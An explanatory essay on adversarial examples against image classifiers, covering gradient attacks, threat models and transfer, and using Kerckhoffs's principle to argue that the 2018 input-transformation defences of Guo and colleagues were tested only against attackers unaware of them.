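# Why adversarial defences fail against attackers who know them, and the Kerckhoffs argument for model-agnostic defences

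## Adversarial examples and what an attacker may know

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered, usually slightly, so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-known examples are images. In one that OpenAI uses as an introduction, an attacker adds a faint, specially computed pattern to a picture of a panda, and an image classifier then labels the picture a gibbon with high confidence. The problem is older than deep learning. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) traces the research back to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter and leave it readable. Interest grew sharply after *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) reported the same weakness in every deep network studied.

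Researchers have since proposed many defences. Some change the model (model-specific defences), and others sit around it and typically clean its inputs (model-agnostic defences). According to *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019), most defence papers turn out to be wrong soon after they appear, often because the defence worked only against attackers who did not take it into account. Security engineers have an old rule against relying on such ignorance. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a system should stay secure even when everything about it except a key is public. Judging a defence by this rule requires stating exactly what the attacker may change and what the attacker knows.

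### Definition, norms and budgets

Let h be a classifier, a function that takes an input x and returns a label, and let y be the correct label for x. An input x' is an adversarial example if

$$d(x, x') \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad h(x') \ne y.$$

Here d measures the distance between two inputs, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make. Papers vary in the details. For instance, *Countering Adversarial Images Using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana et al., 2017) requires only that h(x') differ from h(x), so changing an answer that was already wrong also counts.

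The distance is usually a norm of the difference between the two inputs. In CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes, each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel. That makes 3,072 numbers, scaled here to lie between 0 and 1. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any one of those numbers, so an L∞ budget of 0.031, or 8 of the 255 brightness steps, lets the attacker change all of them by up to 0.031 each. The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

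The two norms can disagree about which change is small. Shift every number by 0.031 and the picture looks almost the same; the L∞ distance is 0.031 and the L2 distance about 1.7. Now switch a single number from 0 to 1, which leaves one coloured speck. Both distances are 1. The first change is much the smaller in L∞ and the larger in L2, so a budget means nothing until someone names the norm. (Some papers also use L0, the number of altered pixels.)

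Carlini and Wagner (2016) concede in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm matches human perception perfectly. Real attackers also need not keep their changes within a norm bound. Carlini and colleagues call the norm-bounded setting "highly limited" but defend it as a minimum test, because a model that fails against small, bounded changes will almost certainly fail in more realistic conditions too.

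### Why small changes are enough

The simplest explanation comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. A linear classifier multiplies each input number by a weight and adds up the results, which gives a score w·x. Suppose an attacker adds a perturbation η, with no entry larger than ε. The score becomes w·x + w·η. To raise it as far as possible, the attacker pushes each number up by ε where its weight is positive and down by ε where its weight is negative, so that η = ε sign(w). Every term now adds to the score, and the total shift is

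$$w \cdot \eta = \varepsilon \sum_i |w_i|.$$

With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 0.031, the shift is 0.031 × 0.01 × 3,072, or about 0.95. Each input contributes just 0.00031. The effect grows with the number of inputs while the limit on the change to each one stays fixed, so pictures, which have thousands of inputs, are easy targets. If each input instead moves up or down by 0.031 at random, the contributions mostly cancel, and the typical shift is about 0.017, some 55 times smaller.

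Whether a shift of 0.95 changes the label depends on how far the score was from the decision boundary. In practice, it is often close enough. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model (logistic regression) to tell handwritten 3s from 7s in MNIST, a benchmark of digit images. Its error rate rose from 1.6% to 99% after the worst-case perturbation with ε = 0.25. That is a large perturbation, but the digits are nearly pure black and white and people can still read them easily. Szegedy and colleagues compared adversarial changes with random noise on the same kind of digits. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1 left the images hardly legible, but 51% still received the right label. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

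Goodfellow and colleagues argued that deep networks, though nonlinear, stay close to linear over short distances because of their usual building blocks. *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021) reviews several rival explanations. One is that adversarial examples lie in rare "pockets" between ordinary inputs. Another is that models rely on features that predict the label well but can be overturned by small changes. The standard attacks need only a gradient, so they do not depend on which explanation is right.

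### How gradient attacks work

The loss L(θ, x, y) is large when a network with weights θ gives a poor answer for input x with correct label y. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight and adjusts the weights to lower it. An attacker instead holds the weights fixed, computes how the loss changes with each pixel (the gradient with respect to x), and adjusts the pixels to raise it.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), from the same paper by Goodfellow and colleagues, does this in one step:

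$$x' = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

Every pixel moves by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss. This is the worst possible perturbation for a linear classifier but only an approximation of it for a deep network, and the approximation gets worse with distance from x. Even so, ε = 0.007, the smallest brightness step in an 8-bit image, was enough to change the panda's classification.

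Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and corrects its course along the way:

1. Start at x, or at a random point within the budget.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every pixel by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
3. Project: if a pixel has drifted more than ε from its original value, bring it back to the limit.
4. Repeat from step 2.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The runs ended at many different points but with very similar losses. From this they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better than PGD. The conjecture assumes that the gradients carry useful information.

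FGSM and PGD fix the budget and look for the most damage within it. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change that produces a chosen wrong label t. In its L2 form it minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \ne t} Z(x')_i - Z(x')_t,\; -\kappa\Big),$$

where δ is the change and Z(x') holds the logits, the raw class scores that the network later turns into probabilities. With κ = 0, the term f is positive while some other class outscores t and falls to zero once t catches up. The constant c sets how much success counts against size, and the attack searches for the smallest c that still works. A larger κ makes the attack continue until t leads by a margin, at the price of a larger change. On undefended networks Carlini and Wagner succeeded on every image they tried. For ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes, they could obtain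 any label they wanted by altering only the lowest-order bit of each pixel value.

### Robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. Both the attack and the budget matter. For example, Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on PGD examples to make it resistant to attack, with an L∞ budget of 8 brightness steps throughout.

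| Attack | Network used to compute the attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 87.3% |
| FGSM | The target itself | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | The target itself | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | The target itself | 45.8% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separate copy, trained the same way | 64.2% |
| PGD, 7 steps | Separate copy, trained on ordinary images | 86.0% |

Someone who tried only the attack in the last row would conclude that the network was almost immune. A measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit, because failed attacks cannot rule out a better one that would lower it. Mądry and colleagues describe an extreme case, an earlier paper that tested its defence only with FGSM and reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7. But an attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every picture the same uniform grey, and no classifier can then tell them apart.

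### Threat models

A threat model states which attacker a defence is meant to withstand. Carlini and colleagues argue that without one, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivially easy to refute. They divide a threat model into the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

The attacker's goal may be any wrong label (an untargeted attack) or one particular wrong label (a targeted attack). A malware author, for example, wants a malicious file to pass as harmless and gains nothing from the reverse error. The attacker's capabilities include the norm and the budget, although for malware the size of the change hardly matters as long as the altered file still does its harm. They also include the point at which the attacker can intervene. Adversarial examples belong to what Biggio and Roli call evasion, in which the attacker alters inputs to a finished model. In poisoning, the attacker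 also tampers with the training data.

Critics of a defence must also keep to its threat model. If the claim is that a defence withstands L2 changes of up to 1.5, an adversarial example within an L∞ budget of 0.1 may still be informative, but it disproves the claim only if the L2 size of the change is also at most 1.5.

### White-box and black-box access, and transfer

A white-box attacker fully knows the system's internals, including its weights, and can compute gradients directly. Black-box attackers don't know the internals, but many can send the system inputs and observe its answers. They also still know something about the system. Biggio and Roli point out that someone attacking an animal classifier knows that it takes pixels as input and was trained on pictures of animals.

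An attacker can often succeed without access to the target model's parameters, because an adversarial example made on one model frequently fools another. This is called transfer. The attacker trains a substitute model on similar data or on labels obtained by querying the target, runs a white-box attack on the substitute, and submits the resulting examples to the target.

How well adversarial examples transfer between models varies widely. Szegedy and colleagues made adversarial examples on each of six small digit classifiers and tried them on the other five. The error rates ranged from 2% to 87%, with the highest between two linear classifiers that differed only in how strongly training had penalised large weights. Between two neural networks of different sizes, the rates were 6.6% in one direction and 20.3% in the other, whereas random noise of greater magnitude caused no errors in either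 network. On the linear account, examples transfer because models trained for the same task end up with similar weights, so the same pattern of signs can cause errors in all of them.

These early figures came from small models and simple digits. *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reported that minimal perturbations transferred relatively poorly between networks on ImageNet. An example that barely crosses one model's decision boundary may not cross another's. Carlini and Wagner used a larger confidence parameter κ to push their examples further across the boundary, and these transferred from an undefended network to a defended one. Hiding a model's weights therefore makes an attack harder but is not a reliable defence.

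### Three meanings of "grey-box"

Grey-box access, or partial knowledge, lies between the two extremes. The term is easy to misread because what is hidden from the attacker differs between papers. Guo and colleagues use it in one sense and Biggio and Roli in another. *Bridging machine learning and cryptography in defence against adversarial attacks* (Taran, Rezaeifar and Voloshynovskiy, 2018) uses it in a third, for a defence that places a secret transformation in front of a classifier.

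| Source | The grey-box attacker knows | Hidden from the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Guo and colleagues | The model's architecture and weights | The defence |
| Taran and colleagues | The system's design, including the defence; the training data; the output for any input | The key and the system's internal values |
| Biggio and Roli (typical case) | The input features and the kind of learning algorithm | The training data and the weights |

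The first two senses of "grey-box" are nearly opposite. The attacker in Guo and colleagues' experiments can compute exact gradients of the model but does not know that a defence will clean the image before it reaches the model. In Taran and colleagues' setting, the attacker knows how the defence works and lacks only the key. "Robust to grey-box attacks" is a far stronger claim in the second sense, at least if the key stays secret.

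### Adaptive attacks

An attacker's knowledge of the model is thus separate from their knowledge of the defence. An adaptive attack is designed after a defence is fixed and uses knowledge of how that defence works. A defence-unaware attack proceeds as if the defence did not exist. A strong published attack run with its default settings is not adaptive, because its inventors tuned it against older defences.

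Defensive distillation shows how much can depend on what the attacker knows. The method trains a network on an earlier network's output probabilities, dividing the logits by a constant during training (100 in the strongest version). The trained network is then used without this division, which makes its logits so large that the output probabilities are almost exactly 0 or 1 and the gradient is small enough to be rounded to zero. A standard gradient attack fails because it has no gradient to follow. In the original tests, the success rate of existing attacks fell from 95% to 0.5%.

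Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, modified a standard attack by scaling the logits back down before computing the gradient and making two other minor changes. The modified attack produced the label they wanted on 96.4% of MNIST images, altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. The defence had disabled the usual way of finding adversarial examples without removing them.

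Older papers sometimes call an attacker who is unaware of the defence "zero-knowledge", but Biggio and Roli use that term for an attacker with black-box access to the model. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of the defence, and regard withstanding them as a bare minimum. Carlini and Wagner had earlier tested defences against such attackers to show that some failed even then. They later regretted not stating this purpose plainly, and asked others to stop citing the work to justify such tests.

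## What Kerckhoffs's principle requires

### From codebooks to open design

In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military telegraph cipher that many commanders could use for years. The second, now called Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands.

Kerckhoffs used "secrecy" to refer to the physical parts of the system, such as tables, code dictionaries and mechanical devices, rather than the key. Many people had to carry these items, and the enemy could capture them in any engagement, so they could leak even if nobody was corrupt. They could also be stolen. During the Peninsular War, a Spaniard stole the French commander Suchet's cipher and used it to help his compatriots retake Mequinenza and Lerida. Kerckhoffs therefore condemned the code dictionary that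 the French army was then using. He wanted a method that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy.

His third requirement is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it at will. Gantmann and Akhawe, in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, remark that people often forget the part about changing it. But if everything except the key may leak, the key has to be easy to replace. Kerckhoffs thought the ability to change keys was essential, but warned that an army could not count on changing them throughout a long campaign.

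Claude Shannon (1949) gave the rule a mathematical form in *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems*, where he assumed that "the enemy knows the system being used". He defined a system as a family of transformations, one for each key, together with the probability of choosing each key. The enemy knows the family and the probabilities but not which key the sender chose. A family with only one transformation gives no secrecy, because the enemy can reverse that transformation.

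Shannon expected the objection that codebreakers often do not know which system they face. He replied that this uncertainty can count as part of the key. If the enemy cannot tell which of three types of cipher is in use, the choice of type is one more unknown with three possible values. Hiding the type therefore adds less uncertainty than adding two random bits to the key, because two bits have four possible values. He also called the assumption that the enemy knows the system pessimistic and therefore safe, but realistic in the long run, since one must expect the enemy to discover any system.

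In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder made the rule one of their design principles for computer systems, under the name "open design". As quoted in the blog post *Friday Star Wars*, they wrote that protection mechanisms "should not depend on the ignorance of potential attackers" but on keys or passwords, which are easier to protect. They added that many reviewers can then examine a mechanism without weakening it, and sceptical users can check it for themselves. The opposite practice is called security through obscurity. The encyclopedia entry *Kerckhoffs' Principle* still lists the principle among the main design rules of modern cryptosystems.

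None of this obliges anyone to publish a design. It obliges the designer to assume that the attacker already has it.

### Why the key is different

Every such system keeps something secret, but a leaked key does less damage than a leaked method and is easier to replace. Suppose a manufacturer builds one secret method into a million devices. Any buyer can take a device apart, and every engineer who worked on it knows the method. One leak exposes all million devices, and the manufacturer must then invent, test and distribute a replacement. If the method is public and each device has its own 128-bit key, a leaked key exposes only one device, which can be secured again with a new key of 16 random bytes.

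A key can be a poor secret if the system's output reveals it. A simple substitution cipher replaces each letter with another and has 26!, or about 4 × 10²⁶, possible keys. But Shannon estimated that about 50 letters of an enciphered English message usually leave only one plausible decryption.

### Two tests for a secret

Carlini and colleagues apply the principle directly to defences against adversarial examples. In their view nobody can reasonably assume that a defence algorithm will stay secret, even if the attacker has only black-box access to the model. They do let the defender keep a small amount of information secret, but it should generally pass two tests:

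1. The defender can efficiently generate a new secret if the old one leaks.
2. An attacker who queries the system cannot extract any information about the secret.

One of their examples is a defence that adds the same secret vector v to every output of a network. If the network computes f(x), users see g(x) = f(x) + v. Replacing v is trivial, so the defence passes the first test, but it fails the second because an attacker who knows f needs only one query to compute v = g(x) − f(x). If f(x) is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the system returns (0.95, 0.03, 0.02), then v is (0.05, −0.04, −0.01), and the attacker can subtract it from every later answer.

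Their other example is randomness that the system draws afresh for each input from a publicly known distribution. An attacker learns nothing about the next draw from earlier ones, and a leaked draw is useless because the system will not use it again. Shannon's enemy likewise knows the probabilities but not the outcome.

A secret that passes both tests is legitimate, but the defence can still fail. An attacker may find a perturbation that succeeds for most draws without guessing the actual one, and Carlini and colleagues warn that an enormous number of possible draws may not make attacks correspondingly harder. Defences that draw a transformation once and keep it as a long-term key face a further difficulty, because an attacker can query the defence repeatedly under the same key.

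Model weights do badly on both tests. Replacing them means training again, which for large models can cost more than many researchers can afford. Replacing a stolen cryptographic key makes the old key useless, but new weights may not undo a leak, because adversarial examples made on the old weights may still transfer to the new ones.

Extraction is possible because every answer a model gives carries some information about its weights. Model stealing, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to build a copy, is a research speciality, and *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good* (2025) deals entirely with how to design and evaluate such attacks. Even an approximate copy may be good enough for attacks developed on it to transfer to the original. A company can have excellent reasons to guard its weights, but a robustness claim that holds only while they stay private is a claim about restricted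 access, and the threat model should include that restriction.

### Who chooses last

The principle also changes what a test result means. Let D be a defended model, and let an attack a turn each test input x_i, with correct label y_i, into an altered input a(x_i) within the budget. For a set of attacks A, the robust accuracy over n test inputs is

$$R_A(D) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \min_{a \in A} \mathbf{1}\big[D(a(x_i)) = y_i\big],$$

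where the bracketed term is 1 if the model answers correctly and 0 if not. The minimum applies to each input separately because an attacker can use a different attack on each. Carlini and colleagues recommend this way of counting. If one attack fools half the images and a second attack fools the other half, each leaves an accuracy of 50% on its own, but an attacker who has both reduces it to zero.

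Now let A₀ be a fixed list of published attacks, and let A be every attack that the threat model permits, including those that someone designs after seeing D. Every attack in A₀ is also in A, so

$$R_{A_0}(D) \ge R_A(D).$$

Testing a defence against a list of existing attacks gives a robustness score equal to or higher than its robustness against an attacker who knows the defence. The two may be equal, but the test cannot show that. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner likewise argue in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) that a defence has to withstand future attacks as well as existing ones. They circumvented seven of the nine defences they tested, all of which had been accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Carlini and colleagues estimate that there is only about one such retest for every ten papers that propose defences.

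Designers widen the gap, often unintentionally, because they know A₀ when they choose D. An invented example shows how, with entries giving the accuracy of two defences against two attacks.

| | Attack 1 | Attack 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Defence P | 80% | 10% |
| Defence Q | 20% | 75% |

If the test list contains only Attack 1, P looks far better than Q. An attacker who learns that P is in use switches to Attack 2, and accuracy drops to 10%.

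Even when everyone knows both attacks, the order of choices matters. A defender who deploys a defence has committed first, and the best accuracy it can then guarantee is 20%, by choosing Q. If the attacker had to commit first, the defender could reply with the better defence and get at least 75%. Shannon drew the same comparison with game theory, where theorists assume that the opponent finds out a player's strategy.

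The same example shows how much a proper secret can help. Suppose the defender tosses a hidden coin for each input to choose between P and Q. The attacker knows about the coin but cannot see how it lands. Attack 1 leaves an average accuracy of 50% and Attack 2 leaves 42.5%, so the guarantee rises from 20% to 42.5%. If the attacker could see each toss, the average would fall to 15%. The coin helps because the attacker must choose an attack without knowing which defence is in use. It would help much less against a third attack that beat both P and Q.

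### What attackers know and what they can do

Kerckhoffs's principle restricts what a defender may assume about the attacker's knowledge. People often confuse this with the attacker's abilities, which the defender may still assume are limited. Every threat model needs some limits of this kind. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker without them could flip bits in the stored weights, corrupt the data before it reaches the model, or change a picture so much that it shows something else. No defence against adversarial examples could withstand all of these. Cryptographers set limits too. Shannon, for example, assumed that the key travels by a route the enemy cannot intercept, such as a messenger.

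A threat model can limit the attacker's capability by assuming that they can change each pixel by at most 8 brightness steps. Assuming that the attacker does not know the system compresses images relies on ignorance instead. The assumption that the attacker uses FGSM is easy to mistake for a limit on capability, but nothing prevents the attacker from running a different attack. Carlini and colleagues insist that a threat model must not restrict the attacker's approach. They can think of few realistic settings in which someone could run 100 steps of gradient descent but not 1,000.

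A query limit that the defender enforces can work even against an attacker who knows about it. Black-box attacks can need more than 100,000 queries, so an effective cap could block some of them. A defence relies on ignorance if it stops attackers only because they have not thought of something.

Model weights are a borderline case of what a defender can treat as secret. A defender who keeps them on a guarded server can fairly assume that attackers have only black-box access to the model. The defender should not assume that the defence method is secret, because one sentence can leak it ("they compress the image first") and attackers can often guess it.

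### What each kind of knowledge is worth

Fenaux and Kerschbaum (2024) examined how much each piece of information helps in practice in *SoK*, a systematisation of existing research. They gathered 83 papers on attacks against image classifiers, all from 2022 or later, and selected 20 for closer study. They sorted the attacker's information into four categories: the model, the data, the training process and the defence. They also compiled the success rates the papers reported. Some of their averages for undefended ImageNet models are below. The rates count every wrong answer, and these models typically get about a quarter of the images wrong without any attack.

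| What the attacker has | Attack | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted labels, by query | MASSA | 99.5% |
| Class scores, by query | Pixle | 98.5% |
| Weights | LGV | 97.1% |
| Weights and training data | BIA | 97.8% |
| No access to the target; its training data, its training method and a set of possible architectures | BIA | 93.5% |
| The same | LGV | 72.4% |

Hiding an undefended model's weights achieves almost nothing if the attacker can send queries. Without queries or weights, LGV loses about 25 percentage points and BIA only about 4. These comparisons are rough because the papers used different target models, norms and budgets.

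Fenaux and Kerschbaum also conclude that the training data is critical for transfer attacks. On CIFAR-10, the AEG attack used the target's training data and reached an error rate of 92.6%, while BIA used unrelated data and reached 47.2%. The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is weak because the two figures come from different methods, and BIA's target was a custom model whose results Fenaux and Kerschbaum treat as unreliable.

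AEG was less effective against defended models. Again without access to the target, it raised the error rates of five defended CIFAR-10 models from between 12.8% and 21.5% to between 21.6% and 52.2%. The error rates under attack average 42.5%, although the paper reports 47.5%. A white-box attack produced an average error rate of 42.1%, but on a different set of defended models, so the similar averages do not show that knowing the weights gives no advantage.

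The survey's largest gap is in the fourth category. None of the 83 papers used any information about a defence, so Fenaux and Kerschbaum could not measure how much such information helps an attacker, which is the issue in Kerckhoffs's principle. The evidence on this comes from individual cases such as defensive distillation, which stopped existing attacks almost completely but failed against the one Carlini and Wagner adapted to it.

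### Do real attackers work this way?

Many security practitioners find the all-knowing attacker unrealistic. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) state this objection in the title of their paper, *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"*. Their collaboration between industry and academia could not identify anyone who had computed gradients to craft a real-world attack, according to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023).

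*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same point about systems that detect network intrusions. Attackers have no access to the model's gradients, and operators do not design these systems for outsiders to query. The features of network traffic also constrain one another, so an attacker cannot alter them as freely as pixels. The paper argues that the most practical attacks are simple changes that require no knowledge of the model, and that most defences against gradient attacks use a lot of resources for little benefit.

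Gilmer and colleagues (2018) had raised a broader complaint in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. As Fenaux and Kerschbaum summarise it, most research on adversarial examples dealt with abstract scenarios that had no direct bearing on any specific security problem. Gilmer and colleagues distinguished five situations by what the attacker may submit:

- a change that people cannot notice
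- a change that preserves the content
- any input that does not look suspicious
- any input that carries the required content
- any input at all

A spammer is in the fourth situation. The email has to deliver its advertisement but doesn't have to resemble any earlier email, so a threat model that limits the attacker to small changes to some original message fits badly. Fenaux and Kerschbaum think the complaint still partly holds. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) likewise finds it unclear how the standard threat model applies to deployed vision systems, and notes that attackers have methods other than adversarial examples.

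These are good objections to treating small norm budgets and white-box access as descriptions of real crime. But both are assumptions about what attackers can do, so the objections don't justify a defence that works only while attackers are unaware of it. If anything, they count against defences that merely disable gradients, since an intruder who makes blind changes doesn't need gradients. It is also possible that nobody has caught attackers computing gradients because easier methods still work.

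*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) offers another answer to the objection. Its main attack, GCG, uses gradients to pick promising changes to a file, tries a number of them and keeps the best. An attacker without gradients could pick changes at random and otherwise do much the same. This should slow the search, but the adversarial examples would still exist.

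Carlini and colleagues add that some reasons to assume a very capable attacker apply even when there is no attacker. If a system fails on one in a billion inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, and a deliberate search is much more likely to find it. They concede to practitioners that where attacks are unlikely and mistakes do little harm, robustness may not be worth even a slight loss of ordinary accuracy. They also doubt that real attackers have much financial motive to make self-driving cars misread road signs, a scenario that papers on the subject often use.

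Obscurity can still be useful as an extra layer. An attacker who does not know how a system cleans its images has to find out, which takes time and queries and may attract attention. Governments often keep secret the ciphers they use for classified material, which is compatible with Kerckhoffs's principle if the ciphers would still be secure if they became public.

Kerckhoffs answered a similar argument about delay. Some authorities held that military orders matter for only three or four hours, so a cipher that takes that long to break is good enough. He replied that some messages stay important for longer, and that an enemy who has broken one message can immediately read every other message in the same key. Hidden defences have the same weakness, because once one attacker has worked out the method, anyone who hears about it can use it without repeating the work.

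A rough calculation using Shannon's measure of uncertainty also shows how little such a layer may add. If an attacker suspects that a system uses one of eight equally likely standard methods of cleaning images, the secret is equivalent to a three-bit key. The attacker can prepare for each method in turn, or look for a single perturbation that works against all of them.

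## The 2018 argument for model-agnostic defences, premise by premise

At ICLR 2018, Guo and colleagues also recommended cleaning images before classification, and they used Kerckhoffs's principle to support it. They divided defences into model-specific ones, which change the classifier, and model-agnostic ones, which try to remove the perturbation from its input. The designer of a model-specific defence trains the network to be smooth, so that small changes to the input cause only small changes to the output, or invariant, so that some changes have no effect. The designer may also train the network on examples of a known attack.

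The case against model-specific defences takes up two sentences of the paper's introduction. With the unstated steps filled in, the whole argument runs as follows:

1. Model-specific defences enforce invariance or smoothness, or train the model on known attacks.
2. They therefore rest on strong assumptions about the attacker, such as which norm the attacker minimises or how many iterations the attack runs.
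3. An attacker who knows this can change the attack.
4. So model-specific defences violate Kerckhoffs's principle.
5. Defences that remove the perturbation from the input assume no particular attack, so they are preferable.

Guo and colleagues admitted that earlier model-agnostic defences had not worked very well and seemed too simple. They wanted better ones that would remove the perturbation, leave enough of the image to classify, and, as Kerckhoffs's principle requires, still work when the attacker has information about the defence.

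### Five ways to clean an image

All five of their defences put a transformation g in front of the classifier h, so the system's output for an input x' is h(g(x')). The first three transformations already existed as defences or standard image processing.

Cropping and rescaling takes 30 random crops of 90 × 90 pixels from a 224 × 224 image, enlarges each to full size and averages the network's predictions. This changes the position and scale of the perturbation, which the attacker computed for one exact placement.

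JPEG compression, here at quality 75 out of 100, discards some of the fine detail in a picture, including part of the perturbation.

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to 3 bits, or eight levels. If the levels are evenly spaced between 0 and 1, they are 0.143 apart, so rounding usually removes a change of 0.03. But about one value in five crosses a rounding boundary, and its change grows to 0.143. If the colour values are evenly spread, the average change after rounding is still about 0.03, so rounding makes the perturbation noisier but no smaller on average.

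### Total variance minimization

The fourth transformation throws away about half of the image at random and rebuilds it as simply as possible. For each colour value in the incoming image x, the system draws a number X that is 1 (keep) or 0 (drop) with equal probability. It then looks for the image z that solves

$$\min_{z} \; \| X \odot (z - x) \|_2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{TV}(z),$$

where ⊙ multiplies entry by entry and λ is 0.03. The first term penalises differences from x, but only at the kept values. The second penalises total variation, which measures fine-scale change:

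$$\mathrm{TV}(z) = \sum_k \Big[ \sum_{i \ge 2} \| z(i,:,k) - z(i-1,:,k) \|_2 + \sum_{j \ge 2} \| z(:,j,k) - z(:,j-1,k) \|_2 \Big].$$

For each colour channel k, this adds up the distance between every row and the one before it, and likewise for the columns. (The paper prints 1 − X in place of X in the first term, which contradicts its own description. With a drop probability of one half, the swap makes no practical difference.)

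Suppose a flat grey picture has one pixel that is 0.03 too bright. Copying this speck into z adds 0.12 to the total variation, because two row differences and two column differences each grow by 0.03. At λ = 0.03, this raises the objective by 0.0036. If the system dropped the pixel, the first term excludes it, and the z that minimises the objective is perfectly flat. If the system kept the pixel, the speck stays, because flattening it would add 0.03 to the first term and remove only 0.0036 from the second.

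By contrast, the method can smooth away noise spread across the whole picture. Suppose every pixel of a flat grey 224 × 224 picture is randomly changed by ±0.03. The total that the method minimises is about 6.0 if it copies the noise at the kept pixels and about 4.8 if it smooths all the noise away, so it chooses the smooth picture. Real photographs are not flat, and the method also blurs some of their detail. Guo and colleagues expected this blurring to do limited harm because no attacker had designed it.

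### Image quilting

The fifth transformation rebuilds the picture from pieces of other pictures. Guo and colleagues collected a million patches of 5 × 5 pixels from random places in the ImageNet training images, none of which an attacker had touched. The system then works through the incoming image:

1. At each point of a fixed grid, take the patch of the incoming image.
2. Find the K patches in the database whose pixel values are closest to it.
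3. Pick one of the K at random and put it in place.
4. Where neighbouring patches overlap, cut along the line that makes the seam least visible.

The finished picture contains only pixels that the attacker never modified, and the database is unlikely to include the patterns found in adversarial perturbations. But the incoming pixels determine which patches the system considers, so an attacker who knows the database could try to steer that choice.

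### What the tests found

Guo and colleagues tested the transformations on ImageNet with ResNet-50, a network that classifies 76% of unaltered images correctly. They used four attacks, which were FGSM, a ten-step iterated version of it (I-FGSM), the Carlini-Wagner L2 attack, and DeepFool. DeepFool treats the decision boundary as flat and moves the image onto it, and they repeated this step five times. They measured an attack's strength as the L2 norm of the change divided by the L2 norm of the image. For example, I-FGSM with ε = 0.03 had a strength of 0.075. Without a defence, FGSM succeeded on 80–90% of images and the other attacks on nearly all.

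The main experiments differed in which network the attacker had and which network classified the result.

| Setting | Network used to compute the attack | Network that classifies the cleaned image | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformation added at test time | Ordinary ResNet-50 | The same network | Cropping: 40–60% of images correct |
| Black-box | Ordinary ResNet-50 | ResNet-50 retrained on transformed images | Quilting: 80–90% of attacks stopped |
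| Grey-box | Retrained ResNet-50 | The same retrained network | Up to about 50% of images correct |

The 80–90% is a share of attacks, not of images. In a related test at strength 0.06, ResNet-50 with quilting classified 64–66% of attacked images correctly and 70% of unaltered ones. An undefended network classified about 76% of unaltered images correctly, and 65 is about 86% of 76, so Guo and colleagues probably calculated the share relative to that accuracy. Their best black-box system combined cropping, total variance minimization and quilting with a different network, Inception-v4. Its accuracy fell only from 75.1% to between 70.4% and 71.5% when they attacked it with images made on ResNet-50.

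In the grey-box setting, bit-depth reduction and JPEG compression did poorly. The other three transformations gave these accuracies at strength 0.06:

| Attack | Cropping | Total variance minimization | Quilting |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 66.3% | 69.7% |
| FGSM | 49.5% | 31.4% | 39.6% |
| I-FGSM | 43.9% | 41.0% | 33.2% |
| DeepFool | 44.9% | 44.7% | 34.5% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 41.1% | 48.4% | 30.5% |

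Combining all three raised accuracy against DeepFool to 51.51%. These are respectable results against attacks that almost always succeeded on the undefended network, but the defences lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 6 to 11 percentage points.

### What the attackers did not know

In all of these experiments, including the grey-box ones, the attacker did not know about the defence and computed the perturbation as if no transformation existed. When Guo and colleagues compared their defences with ensemble adversarial training, which is model-specific, they wrote that their own defences assume the input transformation "is unknown to the adversary", and they acknowledged that this gave their defences an advantage.

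Kerckhoffs's principle rules out exactly that secrecy, so the tests could not show that the transformations satisfy it. According to the argument, model-specific defences violate the same principle.

The labels made this easy to miss. An earlier version of the paper claimed that the best defence eliminated 60% of strong white-box attacks, and it defined a white-box attacker as one who also knows the defence strategy. In the final version's abstract, Guo and colleagues kept the 60% figure but called the attacks grey-box, which fits the experiments better.

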